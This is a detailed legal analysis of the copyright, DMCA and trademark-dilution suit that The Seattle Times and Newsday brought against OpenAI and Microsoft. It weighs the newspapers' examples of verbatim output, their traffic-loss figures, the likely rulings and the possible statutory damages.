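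OpenAI could have obtained the passage without visiting seattletimes.com, since other websites may have quoted or republished it. That would weaken the allegation about scraping but not the copyright claim, because The Seattle Times' rights in its reporting do not depend on where someone copied it from.

The newspapers overstate the example when they say it shows that readers who want to evade a paywall "need only ask ChatGPT for help". Eighty-eight words make up a paragraph or two, and the newspapers do not show that ChatGPT would have supplied the rest of the article. A reader would also need to know the headline and web address.

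### The Newsday passages

The Newsday examples are much weaker. The newspapers print four short passages beside a model's output, with no prompts, model names or publication dates.

| Subject | Longest unbroken match | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane aid for Puerto Rico | 21 words | The output has a gap where Newsday mentions Puerto Rico's central and local governments |
| Long Island employment | 20 words, 17 of them a stock sentence | The sentences before it give different job figures |
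| Kate Spade's fashion company | 19 words | The output has a gap and opens differently |
| Labor Department data | 15 words, all from a version of the same stock sentence | The output adds "state" at the start and "in employment" at the end |

All four matches would break Newsday's rules for its journalists, under which using as few as seven to ten consecutive words without attribution is plagiarism. Copyright law is less strict about short factual passages, and each of these examples has a further problem.

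The two employment examples rest almost entirely on one sentence, which says that the state Labor Department compares each month with the same month a year earlier because the local figures "aren't adjusted to account for seasonal fluctuations". The department gives a similar warning with its own figures. Newsday worded the point differently in another jobs story, so its stock sentence is not the only way to make it. Still, a routine note about statistics is unlikely to get much copyright protection, and readers would not cancel a subscription because ChatGPT had supplied it.

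The sentence is more useful as evidence that OpenAI had Newsday's articles. If Newsday repeated distinctive wording in many stories, a model trained on them would be likely to memorise it. In the longer employment example, however, the model's output gives a figure for government jobs in December, while the Newsday text gives total employment. The newspapers do not say whether the output matches another Newsday article or the model made up the numbers.

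Newsday probably did not write the passage about hurricane aid. *House set to pass $36.5 billion for hurricane, wildfire relief* (Taylor, 2017), an Associated Press story, contains exactly the same words, and Claims Journal (2017) ran them too. Many newspapers pay to print the agency's stories, but they don't normally get the copyright. If the passage is the agency's, Newsday can't base an infringement claim on it, and the model could have learned it from any of the websites that carried the story. OpenAI has also had a licence to the Associated Press text archive since July 2023, although that would not necessarily excuse earlier copying.

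The Kate Spade example has a similar weakness. The longest match is a count of the fashion company's shops. The company described itself in almost the same words on its *kate spade new york* page on Handshake, a recruitment site, and PBS used a nearly identical sentence in its report on the designer's death.

The model's opening words about "a line of sleek handbags" are closer to KABC's *Kate Spade found dead in New York in apparent suicide* (2018), which drew on Associated Press reporting, than to Newsday's version. But the model and Newsday both wrote "more than 140" shops, where the other three have "over 140". The model may have learned this information from Newsday, but it was also available in plenty of other places.

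The Boeing passage is therefore the only example of extended copying in the complaint that clearly comes from a plaintiff's own reporting. The newspapers call it one of many, so they may have stronger examples that they left out. Five examples also can't show how often ordinary users receive such text, which the parties in the consolidated case have tried to measure. The newspapers don't identify any of the five as an answer about current news, even though they say ChatGPT and Copilot copy their latest reporting through retrieval.

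### Lost readers and revenue

The Seattle Times and Newsday describe four kinds of financial harm:

- **Visits.** A reader who gets a full answer from a chatbot does not click through to the newspaper, which then earns less from advertising on its site.
- **Subscriptions.** Fewer readers sign up and more of them cancel.
- **Advertising.** Companies move their spending to ChatGPT, which now carries advertisements in its free and low-cost versions.
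- **Licence fees.** OpenAI and Microsoft used the articles without paying for them, although other publishers have sold similar rights.

These effects are plausible, and D'Auria described much the same problem in Newsday's own report on the suit. But the newspapers do not say how many visits, subscribers or advertisers either has lost. They have those records, and a court will eventually want to see them, though the newspapers do not have to prove an amount at this stage.

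One solid number supports the advertising claim. In August 2026, less than 200 days after introducing ads in the United States, OpenAI announced that the ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year. This shows that ChatGPT competes for advertising, but not that the money came from newspapers. Advertisers could have taken it from their budgets for Google or Facebook.

The newspapers say that most ChatGPT users are unlikely to click through to an article after reading ChatGPT's version. They cite a 2025 Pew Research Center study of people who saw AI summaries in Google's search results. ChatGPT users may behave the same way, but the study did not test that.

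### The 47 per cent fall in search traffic

As evidence of harm, the newspapers say that search engines sent about 47 per cent fewer readers to "mid-sized regional and metro daily publishers, like Newsday and The Seattle Times" between December 2024 and December 2025, compared with a drop of about 22 per cent for larger national publishers.

The newspapers cite Goodwin's *Small publisher search traffic fell 60% over two years*, which summarises Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026). Axios got the numbers from Chartbeat, which measures traffic for thousands of websites around the world. Chartbeat has not published the data itself, according to Search Engine Journal.

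The original figures differ from the newspapers' account in three ways. The 47 per cent fall was over two years, not one. The period from December 2024 to December 2025 applies to a different Chartbeat figure, a 34 per cent drop in page views from Google Search. And Chartbeat grouped websites by average daily page views, not by whether they were regional or national newspapers. Medium-sized sites had 10,000 to 100,000 daily page views, and large ones had more.

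Both newspapers are large by that measure. The monthly page views they gave the court work out to nearly a million a day for The Seattle Times and about 1.7 million for Newsday. The figure for their group is 22 per cent, less than half the one they used. That figure is an average across many kinds of websites, so either newspaper may have done better or worse.

Most of the decline was probably in visits from Google, which is not a defendant. Chartbeat measured visits from traditional search engines, and the two largest sources of those are Google Search and Google Discover, a feed of recommended articles. Google began showing AI Overviews, which are machine-written summaries, above search results in May 2024. In Michigan Public's *Online news publishers face 'extinction-level event' from Google's AI-powered search* (2025), publishers blamed these summaries for much of their lost traffic.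 Axios' *The digital world disruption* (July 2026) also blamed Google for answering questions on its own pages instead of sending people to websites.

OpenAI and Microsoft could still be responsible for some of the fall. Someone who asks ChatGPT a question instead of searching Google never appears in Google's referrals, and Microsoft has its own search engine. Chartbeat counts the visits that reach a website, so its data can't show whether a missing reader stayed on Google, went to ChatGPT or lost interest in the news.

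Chatbots send little traffic in return. Axios reported that page views from ChatGPT referrals more than tripled during 2025, but that chatbots still accounted for less than 1 per cent of all referrals to publishers. The newspapers can argue that traffic is low because users are satisfied with the chatbot's answer, and OpenAI can respond that few people use ChatGPT to read the news.

Total traffic also fell less than search traffic. Weekly page views across Chartbeat's publishers fell by 6 per cent between 2024 and 2025, which Axios called normal for a year without major elections. More readers were coming directly to news sites or through email and apps. Newspapers with loyal readers, such as Newsday, are well placed to benefit from that change. To show that OpenAI and Microsoft harmed them, the two newspapers will need their own traffic and subscription records, and a way to separate the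 effect of chatbots from that of Google.

### False attribution

The Seattle Times and Newsday also say that chatbots damage their reputations by sometimes attributing invented material to them and sometimes crediting their reporting to somebody else. Both kinds of error are plausible, because language models do produce false citations.

But the newspapers give no examples. They do not quote an invented article or say which product made such a mistake, when it happened or what the user had asked. The Alden papers gave specific examples in 2024, such as the nonexistent Denver Post research on asthma. The Seattle Times and Newsday base part of their trademark claims on the same kind of error, so they will need examples of their own.

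## The seven legal claims

The Seattle Times and Newsday bring four claims about copying and three trademark claims. Two of the copying claims allege copyright infringement. The other two, under the DMCA, concern missing copyright management information (CMI), such as bylines and copyright notices. The trademark claims are mainly about chatbots putting the papers' names on material the papers never published.

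Judge Stein has already considered most of these claims in earlier suits. The Southern District of New York's *Opinion* (2025), which he issued on 4 April, addressed early requests by OpenAI and Microsoft to dismiss parts of the suits by The New York Times, the Daily News group and the Center for Investigative Reporting. A judge considering such a request assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they add up to a plausible claim, so a claim that survived can still fail later for lack of proof.

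| Claim in the earlier suits | Result for OpenAI | Result for Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Direct infringement through summaries (Center for Investigative Reporting) | Dismissed | No request to dismiss |
| Vicarious infringement (Times, Daily News group) | No request to dismiss | No request to dismiss |
| Removal of CMI (all three) | Daily News group and Center for Investigative Reporting continued, Times dismissed | All dismissed |
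| Distribution of copies without CMI (all three) | All dismissed | All dismissed |
| Federal trademark dilution (four Daily News group papers) | Continued | No request to dismiss |
| New York trademark dilution (same four papers) | No request to dismiss | Continued |
| Contributory infringement (all three) | All continued | All continued |
| Unfair competition (Times, Daily News group) | Dismissed | Dismissed |

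Stein permanently dismissed the summary and unfair competition claims but let the publishers rewrite their DMCA claims. Some of the 2025 results may be out of date, because the court dismissed further claims in the Times and Ziff Davis suits in August 2026. The Seattle Times and Newsday do not bring the last two claims in the table.

### Direct infringement

To win this claim, the newspapers must prove that they own the copyrights and that OpenAI and Microsoft copied protected expression from the articles, not just facts. Ownership should be simple to prove for most staff-written articles, which both papers register, but not for agency stories such as the one on hurricane aid.

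The newspapers put every kind of copying into a single claim: building datasets, training models, retrieving articles and producing answers. Ziff Davis made separate claims for training and for answers. Using a single claim doesn't reduce what the two papers have to prove about each kind of copying.

Fair use is the largest obstacle to the claims over training. But the newspapers must first show which articles OpenAI copied, and the five news plaintiffs have found this difficult. They sued over more than 10.8 million articles, but OpenAI says their own experts traced only 6.3 million to its training, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. The Times and the Daily News group now want summary judgment only for articles that closely match a text in the defendants' files. At least 80 per cent of an article's three-word sequences must appear in that text, and the two must share 16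 consecutive words. The publishers would leave weaker matches to a jury.

The Seattle Times and Newsday allege that OpenAI and Microsoft copied all of their registered works. If the two papers had the same success rate as the five news plaintiffs, about two in five of those works would drop out of the training claim. The share could be quite different, because The Seattle Times is suing over articles going back to 1928.

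For chatbot answers, the usual test is whether an ordinary reader would conclude that the answer was a copy of the article, leaving aside the facts they share. The Center for Investigative Reporting complained about "abridgments" of its articles, which were mostly bullet-point summaries by ChatGPT and Copilot. Under this test, Stein ruled that the abridgments did not infringe, because they arranged the facts differently from the originals and used different sentences and phrasing.

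That is a serious problem for the two newspapers, which object to chatbots that "synthesize" their reporting as well as those that repeat it. The ruling does not excuse verbatim passages such as the one on Boeing. Stein looked only at the examples in one exhibit, so a closer paraphrase could still infringe.

OpenAI later cited the ruling to argue that ChatGPT's summaries of books were no different from its summaries of news articles, according to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025). Stein let the book authors' claim continue. But a summary of a novel repeats plots and characters that the novelist invented, unlike the facts in a news report.

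### Vicarious infringement

A company can be liable for copying it did not do itself if it had the right and ability to control the copying and a direct financial interest in it. It does not need to have known about the infringement. The newspapers use this rule mainly to hold Microsoft responsible for OpenAI's training.

The financial interest is easier to prove than control, given how much money Microsoft receives from OpenAI. The newspapers say that Microsoft helped design a supercomputer to hold the training data and could control the "processes and computing infrastructure" involved in the copying. They do not say that Microsoft chose what went into the datasets or could veto OpenAI's choices, and Microsoft is only a minority shareholder in OpenAI. The contracts between the two companies may give Microsoft more power than outsiders can see, but the newspapers would need to establish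 that.

The newspapers make the same claim against several OpenAI holding companies for the acts of the companies beneath them. This part of the complaint is carelessly drafted. It accuses OpenAI LP of controlling OpenAI OpCo, although the newspapers say elsewhere that these are the old and new names of one company. It also leaves out the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, so the claim does not cover the two bodies now in charge of ChatGPT. A court would normally let the newspapers correct these mistakes.

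Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft asked Stein to dismiss the vicarious claims in 2025, so his opinion doesn't address how much control vicarious liability requires. He may soon have to decide. Microsoft is seeking summary judgment on every claim against it in the Times and Daily News suits, PPC Land reported, and book authors discuss vicarious infringement in a brief that the Authors Guild (2026) published. If Stein finds that OpenAI's training was fair use, Microsoft can't be vicariously liable for it, because fair use isn't infringement.

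### Removal of copyright information

Section 1202(b)(1) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids intentionally removing copyright management information (CMI). The newspapers must prove that their articles carried CMI, that OpenAI or Microsoft removed it intentionally, and that the company knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that the removal would help someone infringe copyright or would hide an infringement.

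Both newspapers put a copyright notice at the bottom of every article page, and they say their articles also carried authors' names and titles. The file behind a web page also contains menus, links and computer code. When OpenAI built WebText, it used two programs, Dragnet and Newspaper, to separate the article from everything else.

The Center for Investigative Reporting gave Stein the fullest account of how Dragnet and Newspaper work. Dragnet keeps the main text of a page and drops the footer, where the copyright notice usually is. It typically can't pick out the author or title. Newspaper can't extract footers or copyright notices. The Center alleged that OpenAI used both programs so that one would back up the other, and that it chose not to collect authors and titles with Newspaper to keep the results consistent with Dragnet's.

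In April 2025, Stein let the Daily News group and the Center continue their claims against OpenAI because both had named the programs and explained what the programs left out. The Times had argued that OpenAI must have removed the notices during training because they were missing from ChatGPT's answers. Stein was not convinced, since ChatGPT had produced only excerpts and the notices might still have been in the training data. The Times has since amended its complaint, and its claim is among those at issue in OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

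The Seattle Times and Newsday name both programs, so their claim against OpenAI resembles the two that survived. But it is less detailed, alleging only that OpenAI used "the same or substantially similar" methods on their articles. The evidence is better for The Seattle Times, which appears on OpenAI's list of WebText sources, than for Newsday. The newspapers don't say which programs OpenAI used to prepare later datasets.

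The removal claim against Microsoft will probably fail unless the newspapers add to it. Stein dismissed all three earlier versions because the publishers had given no facts about Microsoft removing anything. The two newspapers allege removal by Microsoft in one sentence, on information and belief, and do not explain how it happened. Rakoff (2025), in *Opinion and Order*, had already dismissed The Intercept's claims against Microsoft for good.

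To have standing to sue, a publisher must also have suffered a concrete harm. Raw Story and AlterNet lost on this point in November 2024. Two weeks later another judge in Manhattan, Jed Rakoff, let The Intercept's similar claim against OpenAI continue. Skadden's *Digital Millennium Copyright Act Claims in AI Training Cases* (2024) discusses the two decisions together. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Intercept Media, Inc. v. Open AI, Inc* (2025), Rakoff reasoned that removing CMI harms the same kind of property right as copyright infringement does.

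Stein agreed with Rakoff and added that removing CMI could cost publishers subscriptions and licence fees by hiding the infringement behind a chatbot's answers. He is therefore unlikely to follow the Raw Story decision if he hears the case brought by The Seattle Times and Newsday, although an appeals court could disagree with him.

### OpenAI's "side effect" defence

OpenAI says its scripts extract the useful block of language from a web page and do not search for copyright information, so the loss of a notice is at most a "side effect". The raw file of a page contains thousands of lines of code, with authors' names and titles scattered through it, and a model trained on all of that would mainly produce more code.

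The claim over removing copyright management information (CMI) depends on what "intentionally" means. The publishers say the two programs were publicly known to leave out CMI, and that OpenAI's data scientists would have known it too. OpenAI answers that knowing is not enough; removal has to be the purpose. It notes that a 1995 bill would have applied to anyone who "knowingly" removed CMI, but Congress passed a law with "intentionally" instead.

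OpenAI's strongest precedent is *McGucken v. Shutterstock* (2026), because it comes from the Second Circuit, the appeals court whose decisions Stein must follow. Shutterstock, which hosts images, stripped the hidden data from every picture that users uploaded, which removed a photographer's copyright details. The court upheld a ruling, made without a trial, in Shutterstock's favor. The evidence showed that the company stripped the data mainly to avoid viruses and protect personal information, not for any reason related to infringement.

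Stein ruled on the publishers' claims before *McGucken*, which makes his April 2025 opinion a less reliable guide to intent. But he could distinguish the two cases, because Shutterstock stripped the data for a reason unrelated to copying anyone's work, while OpenAI stripped web pages to prepare them for training, which the publishers say was itself an infringement.

*Beaulier v. Meta* (August 2026) looks closer to OpenAI's situation. In the passages OpenAI quotes, a federal court in California said that "retaining useful portions of information and discarding the rest" does not show intent. The court dismissed the claim, and although California decisions don't bind Stein, OpenAI could use the same reasoning to challenge The Seattle Times and Newsday's claim before the newspapers get access to OpenAI's records.

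The publishers' best reply is probably their allegation that OpenAI could have collected authors and titles with Newspaper but decided not to. If that is true, OpenAI made a choice specifically about copyright information. OpenAI can respond that it wanted consistent data and was not trying to remove bylines. The publishers are confident enough to seek summary judgment themselves on three elements of the claim, according to PPC Land.

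Even deliberate removal is lawful under this section unless it helps or hides an infringement. OpenAI argues that it extracted text for training, and that if training is fair use, there was no infringement to help. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria in California accepted this argument. If Stein accepts it too, a finding of fair use would also defeat most of the CMI claim.

The publishers also argue that OpenAI hid the ownership of their articles from users by removing the notices from its training data. If OpenAI had kept the notices, they say, ChatGPT would have repeated them along with the articles. OpenAI calls this speculation and says the publishers' experts ran no experiment to test it. Its own expert reviewed 68 alleged cases of regurgitation from 108 million conversations and concluded that the source would have been obvious to the user in 63 of the 68 cases.

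The Boeing passage has the same weakness, because the prompt had already identified the article. The Seattle Times and Newsday also complain that OpenAI did not tell publishers it was copying their articles. Leaving the notices in would have done little to inform them, because OpenAI has kept most of its training data private.

### Distribution without copyright information

Section 1202(b)(3) applies to a company that distributes copies of a work knowing that someone has removed the copyright management information (CMI) without permission. As with removal, the company must also have had reason to know that distributing the copies would help or hide an infringement. The Seattle Times and Newsday allege that OpenAI and Microsoft distributed such copies to users and to each other. Judge Stein rejected both theories in April 2025.

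For copies sent to users, he required a reproduction of all or substantially all of the article. Otherwise, he reasoned, anyone who quoted a few paragraphs without a copyright notice might be liable. The Times and the Daily News group had shown only excerpts, and many of the Times's excerpts broke off mid-sentence. The Boeing passage is also an excerpt, so on current evidence the two newspapers fail this test too.

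The Center for Investigative Reporting had relied on Satya Nadella's remark that "we have the data" to support its claim that the companies passed copies between them. Stein read the remark in the context of the interview and concluded that Nadella was talking about Microsoft's ability to carry on without OpenAI. The remark did not show that OpenAI had sent Microsoft anyone's articles. The Seattle Times and Newsday quote the same remark but don't say when or how the companies exchanged copies.

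Ziff Davis later succeeded where the others had failed, for reasons Stein (2025) gave that December in *Opinion & Order*. It alleged that OpenAI had published a sample of WebText containing hundreds of Ziff Davis articles in full, under a licence that let anyone copy, distribute or sell the data. It also produced what it said were complete articles output by ChatGPT. OpenAI objected that displaying text to a user is not distributing it. Stein answered that distribution can include a transfer of ownership, and that OpenAI claims in its terms of use to transfer ownership of ChatGPT's output to the user.

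The Seattle Times and Newsday cite those terms of use and mention the published sample, but they don't say whether any of their articles are in it. The Seattle Times should check, because its place on the list of WebText sources gives it a reasonable chance of finding some complete articles, which would make its claim against OpenAI much stronger. OpenAI would probably argue that it was too late to sue over them.

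Stein left open whether links to the original articles count as CMI, which could matter for answers from the live web. Under the DMCA, a link to copyright information can count as CMI, and OpenAI argued that some of the answers Ziff Davis complained about linked to the original articles. If those links count, a ChatGPT answer that links to its source may not be missing CMI.

### Federal trademark dilution

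Trademark dilution law protects famous names even when nobody is confused about who is selling what. The newspapers must prove that their names were famous before OpenAI and Microsoft began using them commercially, and that this use is likely to cause blurring or tarnishment.

The Seattle Times and Newsday allege trademark dilution by both blurring and tarnishment. They say that if chatbots attach the papers' names to machine-written text, people will stop associating those names only with the papers' own journalism, and that false stories will damage their reputation for accuracy. They also count answers that credit their reporting to somebody else as tarnishment, which makes little sense because an answer that leaves out a newspaper's name can't easily dilute it.

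The main obstacle is the requirement that the mark be famous, which federal law defines as "widely recognized by the general consuming public of the United States". A name well known only in one region, or only among people who follow the news closely, does not qualify.

In April 2025, Stein accepted that four regional newspapers had plausibly alleged fame, which was enough for their claim to proceed. The New York Daily News, the Chicago Tribune, The Mercury News of San Jose and The Denver Post had cited more than a century of publication, circulation in all 50 states, attention from national broadcasters such as CNN and Fox News, and their Pulitzer Prizes. The Mercury News had won two Pulitzers, far fewer than either The Seattle Times or Newsday.

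That ruling gives the two newspapers a fair chance of surviving a motion to dismiss, but they say less about their national reach than the four Alden papers did. They don't allege circulation in every state or give a figure for national advertising. The Seattle Times says it reaches about 1.7 million adults a month in the Seattle–Tacoma area, and Newsday describes a strong presence on Long Island and in New York City. Both say their names are known to "the news-media consuming public", a narrower group than the law requires.

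A large audience may not be enough to show that a trademark is famous. When Ziff Davis claimed fame for seven of its names, Stein accepted only Mashable. The websites whose names he rejected, including CNET and IGN, had between 3.2 million and 23.9 million visitors a month, but Ziff Davis had described the publications' popularity without connecting it to the trademarks. The Seattle Times and Newsday avoid that mistake by saying they publish under the registered names, but their websites have only about 6 million and 2.1 million monthly visitors.

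If the claim reaches trial, the newspapers will need evidence that ordinary Americans recognise their names, most likely from a national survey. Even if every visitor to seattletimes.com were a different American, they would make up less than 2 per cent of the population. The share who recognise the name is probably higher, because plenty of people know of newspapers they never read, but neither paper has offered a figure. Pulitzer Prizes are better evidence of a reputation among journalists than of fame among the general public. The newspapers' allegations so far make it doubtful that they could prove either name is famous nationwide.

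### Dilution under Washington and New York law

Fame should be easier to prove under state law. The Seattle Times sues under a Washington statute and argues that its name is famous in that state. It has used the name since at least 1896, and its monthly audience around Seattle and Tacoma is large for a state of about 8 million people. A jury could find the name famous in Washington even if it doubted that many people in Florida had heard of the paper.

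Newsday sues under section 360-l of New York's General Business Law, arguing that its name is distinctive and has acquired "secondary meaning", which in law means that the public connects the name with one source. Newsday has published under that name since 1940, so secondary meaning should be much easier to prove than national fame.

In 2025 Microsoft challenged the Daily News group's New York claim on constitutional grounds, arguing that New York was in effect regulating business in other states. Stein disagreed, because the law does not favour New York companies over outsiders and covers marks on goods sold or transported in the state. He had no reason to consider Washington's law, but the same reasoning would probably apply if that law is equally neutral.

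Neither state claim removes the newspapers' need for examples of chatbots misusing their names.

### Claims the newspapers left out

Unlike the three earlier publishers, The Seattle Times and Newsday do not allege contributory infringement, which would make OpenAI and Microsoft liable for helping users infringe. In those cases, OpenAI and Microsoft argued that they could be liable only if they knew of specific infringements or deliberately ignored them. Stein applied a broader standard in the April 2025 opinion, under which having reason to know of infringement is enough. He pointed to widely publicised reports of users getting copyrighted text out of chatbots, and to The New York Times's warnings to the companies.

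They also leave out unfair competition, which The New York Times and the Daily News group had used to try to protect the facts in breaking news. A doctrine that began with a 1918 Supreme Court case sometimes lets a publisher sue a rival that takes its fresh news and sells it as the rival's own. Stein dismissed the claim partly because many of the publishers' prompts had asked for specific articles by title. Since the user had already named the source, ChatGPT was hardly presenting the news as OpenAI's own reporting.

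The newspapers quote their terms of service but do not sue for breach of contract. The Seattle Times' current terms, dated July 2026, forbid using its articles to train or ground AI. Newsday's terms have prohibited AI training since October 2023. OpenAI had released GPT-4 by then, so the quoted versions came too late to cover the training of its early models.

The newspapers also bring no claim for circumventing their paywalls, although they allege that OpenAI and Microsoft did so. Section 1201 of the DMCA prohibits breaking through technical barriers to copyrighted work. Ziff Davis sued OpenAI under that section for allegedly ignoring its robots.txt files, and lost that claim. Judge Stein compared such a file to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass. Sookman (2025), in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*, described the ruling as the first on the question in AI copyright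 litigation.

That decision does not settle whether getting around a paywall is illegal, because a paywall is more than a request. The answer would largely depend on how the paywall was bypassed. PPC Land reported that Common Crawl's program captures some paywalled articles because it never runs the code that checks for a subscription. The newspapers could argue that this amounts to bypassing a lock, while OpenAI could argue that the website had already sent the text to anyone who requested the page. OpenAI could also argue that Common Crawl, not OpenAI, collected the articles. The newspapers have not publicly explained why they left out any of these claims.

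## Damages and the request to destroy the models

The Seattle Times and Newsday leave it to the court to decide how much OpenAI and Microsoft owe them. The total will depend on how the court counts their articles, when the papers registered them and how long ago OpenAI copied them.

The Seattle Times and Newsday ask for:

- statutory damages for copyright infringement, or their actual losses plus the profits OpenAI and Microsoft made from the infringement
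- separate damages for each violation involving copyright management information (CMI)
- a permanent injunction against further infringement
- the impoundment or destruction of all copies of their articles, and of every dataset and language model that incorporates them
- a ban on diluting their trademarks, along with profits and triple damages
- their legal costs and lawyers' fees

The newspapers are asking for legal fees, which US courts can award to whichever side wins a copyright case. If the newspapers lose, they could have to pay part of OpenAI's and Microsoft's legal bills. But judges consider whether the losing side's position was reasonable, and the newspapers' position probably would be, because the law on AI training is unsettled.

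### The price of one infringement

A copyright owner who seeks statutory damages does not have to prove any loss. Under section 504(c) of the Copyright Act, the award is between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work. A court can award up to $150,000 per work if the infringement was wilful, or as little as $200 if the infringer had no reason to know it was infringing. The lower minimum is normally unavailable when the published work carried a copyright notice, and both newspapers put one on every article page.

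A plaintiff gets one award per work, however many times the defendant copied it. If OpenAI trained 30 models on the same Newsday article, Newsday would get one award for that article. If OpenAI and Microsoft were jointly liable, they would share that award. A jury would choose the amount within the range.

To win the $150,000 maximum, the newspapers must show that the defendants knew they were infringing or recklessly ignored the possibility. As evidence, they rely on the lawsuits that other publishers have brought since December 2023. But a lawsuit is only an accusation, and OpenAI can argue that it sincerely believed training was fair use. Two federal judges in California ruled in 2025 that training on books was fair use in the cases before them, so it is harder to call OpenAI's belief reckless. The rulings help OpenAI less with models it had already trained by then.

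Section 1203(c) sets damages of $2,500 to $25,000 for each copyright management information (CMI) violation. The minimum is more than three times the minimum for ordinary copyright infringement.

What counts as one violation is less clear. In *McClatchey v. Associated Press* (2007), a federal court in Pennsylvania counted a single violation when the AP sent one photograph to its many subscribers. Under that approach, damages would not increase with the number of ChatGPT users. The newspapers could still argue that OpenAI committed a new violation each time it stripped copyright information from an article for a new dataset.

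The newspapers can choose actual damages and profits instead, at any time before final judgment. The Second Circuit allows a copyright owner to claim the licence fee it should have received. OpenAI was reportedly offering news organisations $1 million to $5 million a year in 2024. At that rate, a five-year licence would be worth $5 million to $25 million to each paper. Profits would be harder to work out, because the newspapers can recover only the part that came from infringing their articles, and OpenAI also trained its models on text from a vast number of other sources.

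### Late registration

A newspaper can register an article years after publishing it and still sue, but it may lose the right to statutory damages. Section 412 of the Copyright Act bars statutory damages and lawyers' fees for infringement that began before registration, unless the work was registered within three months of first publication.

Suppose The Seattle Times published an article on 1 March and OpenAI copied it on 1 April. The newspaper could claim statutory damages if it registered the article in May, but only its actual losses and the defendants' profits from that copying if it waited until July.

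The Copyright Office lets newspapers register a month of issues with one application, so a paper that files promptly every month should meet the deadline. The Seattle Times says it maintains "a diligent copyright registration program", but whether it filed in time depends on the registration dates.

Late registration can also affect damages for copying done after registration. In *Troll Co. v. Uneeda Doll Co.* (2007), the Second Circuit held that an owner can't get statutory damages for infringement that began before registration and continued after it. If OpenAI copied an article for GPT-2 in 2019 and the newspaper registered it in 2022, OpenAI could argue that training GPT-4 on the article continued the earlier infringement. The newspapers would answer that each new model involved a separate decision to copy.

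Section 412 does not apply to damages for removing copyright management information (CMI). The newspapers could therefore still recover at least $2,500 under the DMCA for an article they registered too late for ordinary statutory damages, if they can prove that OpenAI intentionally removed the article's CMI.

### Counting articles or issues

Statutory damages are awarded per "work", which could mean a single article or a whole day's newspaper. PPC Land reported that the five news plaintiffs have asked Judge Stein to rule that each article counts separately. A hypothetical newspaper with 100,000 registered articles published in 1,000 daily issues would have 100,000 works if each article counts, but only 1,000 if each issue does.

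| Award per work | Counted per article | Counted per issue |
|---|---|---|
| $750 (minimum) | $75 million | $750,000 |
| $30,000 (ordinary maximum) | $3 billion | $30 million |
| $150,000 (wilful maximum) | $15 billion | $150 million |

These sums assume that the newspaper registered every article in time and wins its claim on each one. The Seattle Times and Newsday list their registered works in two exhibits but give no total in the main text of their complaint.

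The gap is even wider for The New York Times. It is suing over 6,030,928 articles published between 1928 and 2024, according to PPC Land. At the minimum of $750 per article, damages would be about $4.5 billion. If the court counted each issue as one work instead, there would be roughly 35,000 works and the minimum would fall to about $27 million. At the maximum for wilful infringement, the per-article total would be about $905 billion, more than OpenAI's valuation in March 2026.

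No court is likely to award anything close to that. In *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway v. Williams* (1919), the Supreme Court recognised that the Constitution forbids statutory awards wildly out of proportion to the offence. A jury could also choose a figure near the bottom of the range, or the parties could settle for one. Anthropic's 2025 settlement with book authors paid about $3,000 a book, four times the statutory minimum.

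OpenAI and Microsoft can rely on Section 504(c), which treats all the parts of a compilation as one work. The Copyright Act defines compilations to include collective works, such as an issue of a periodical. In *Bryant v. Media Right Productions* (2010), the Second Circuit applied the rule to music albums and allowed one award per album, even though each song could have its own copyright. The publishers therefore can't get a separate award for each article just by showing that they own a separate copyright in it.

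But the publishers' best argument also comes from *Bryant*, because the court looked at how the owner had issued the songs. The record company had released them as albums. In *EMI Christian Music Group v. MP3tunes* (2016), the same court allowed separate awards for songs that the owners had also sold individually. News websites publish each article on its own page, which readers can find, link to and share without seeing the rest of the day's paper.

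OpenAI could respond that Newsday sells subscriptions to its whole website, not single articles, which makes the site more like an album. The Copyright Office also treats news websites as collective works in its 2024 bulk registration scheme for them. Even so, the publishers seem to have the stronger case for articles that appeared online. OpenAI's collection of individual web pages helps them less, since the defendants in *Bryant* had sold individual songs and the court still counted albums.

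The defendants have the advantage on older articles. Before The Seattle Times launched its first website in August 1995, it published its journalism as complete printed papers. Two-thirds of The New York Times's articles in the case date from before 1981, according to OpenAI's figures reported in PPC Land. A judge could reasonably count recent articles individually and older ones by the issue.

Stein's answer would not formally bind The Seattle Times and Newsday, which did not file the motions, but it would strongly indicate what their own case is worth. The motions were still pending on 11 November, according to Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026). If Stein counted by issue, the newspapers might recover more by claiming lost licence fees. In the hypothetical above, the $750,000 minimum is less than one year's payment at the low end of OpenAI's reported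 offers.

### The three-year limit

Copyright owners have three years to sue after a claim arises. OpenAI built WebText and trained GPT-2 and GPT-3 more than five years before the newspapers sued in September 2026, and it released GPT-4 about three and a half years before. If the three years began when OpenAI copied the articles, the newspapers would be too late to sue over any of those models.

The Second Circuit applies the discovery rule, which starts the three years later, when the owner discovers the infringement or should have discovered it with reasonable care. In *Warner Chappell Music v. Nealy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an owner who sues in time under this rule can recover damages for the older infringement too. The justices assumed that the discovery rule was valid without deciding whether it was, so the Court could still reject it in a later case.

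OpenAI argued that some claims by earlier news plaintiffs were too late. The New York Times had sued in December 2023, and OpenAI asked Judge Stein to dismiss the newspaper's direct infringement claims over copying before December 2020. He refused in April 2025, as IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) reported, and also rejected the argument against the other publishers. OpenAI had to show that the publishers knew or should have known about the copying, and it had not done so at that early stage, though it can raise the defense again with evidence.

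The timing of the new suit suggests that the newspapers had this limit in mind. They sued nearly four months before the third anniversary of The New York Times's widely reported complaint. After that date, it would have been much harder to argue that a newspaper could not have known about OpenAI's copying. Neither paper has explained the timing, and they may also have wanted to file before Stein ruled on fair use.

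Newsday had an earlier date to worry about, because its terms of service have banned the use of its articles for AI training since 12 October 2023. It clearly knew by then that such training was a possibility, and it sued five weeks before the third anniversary of that change.

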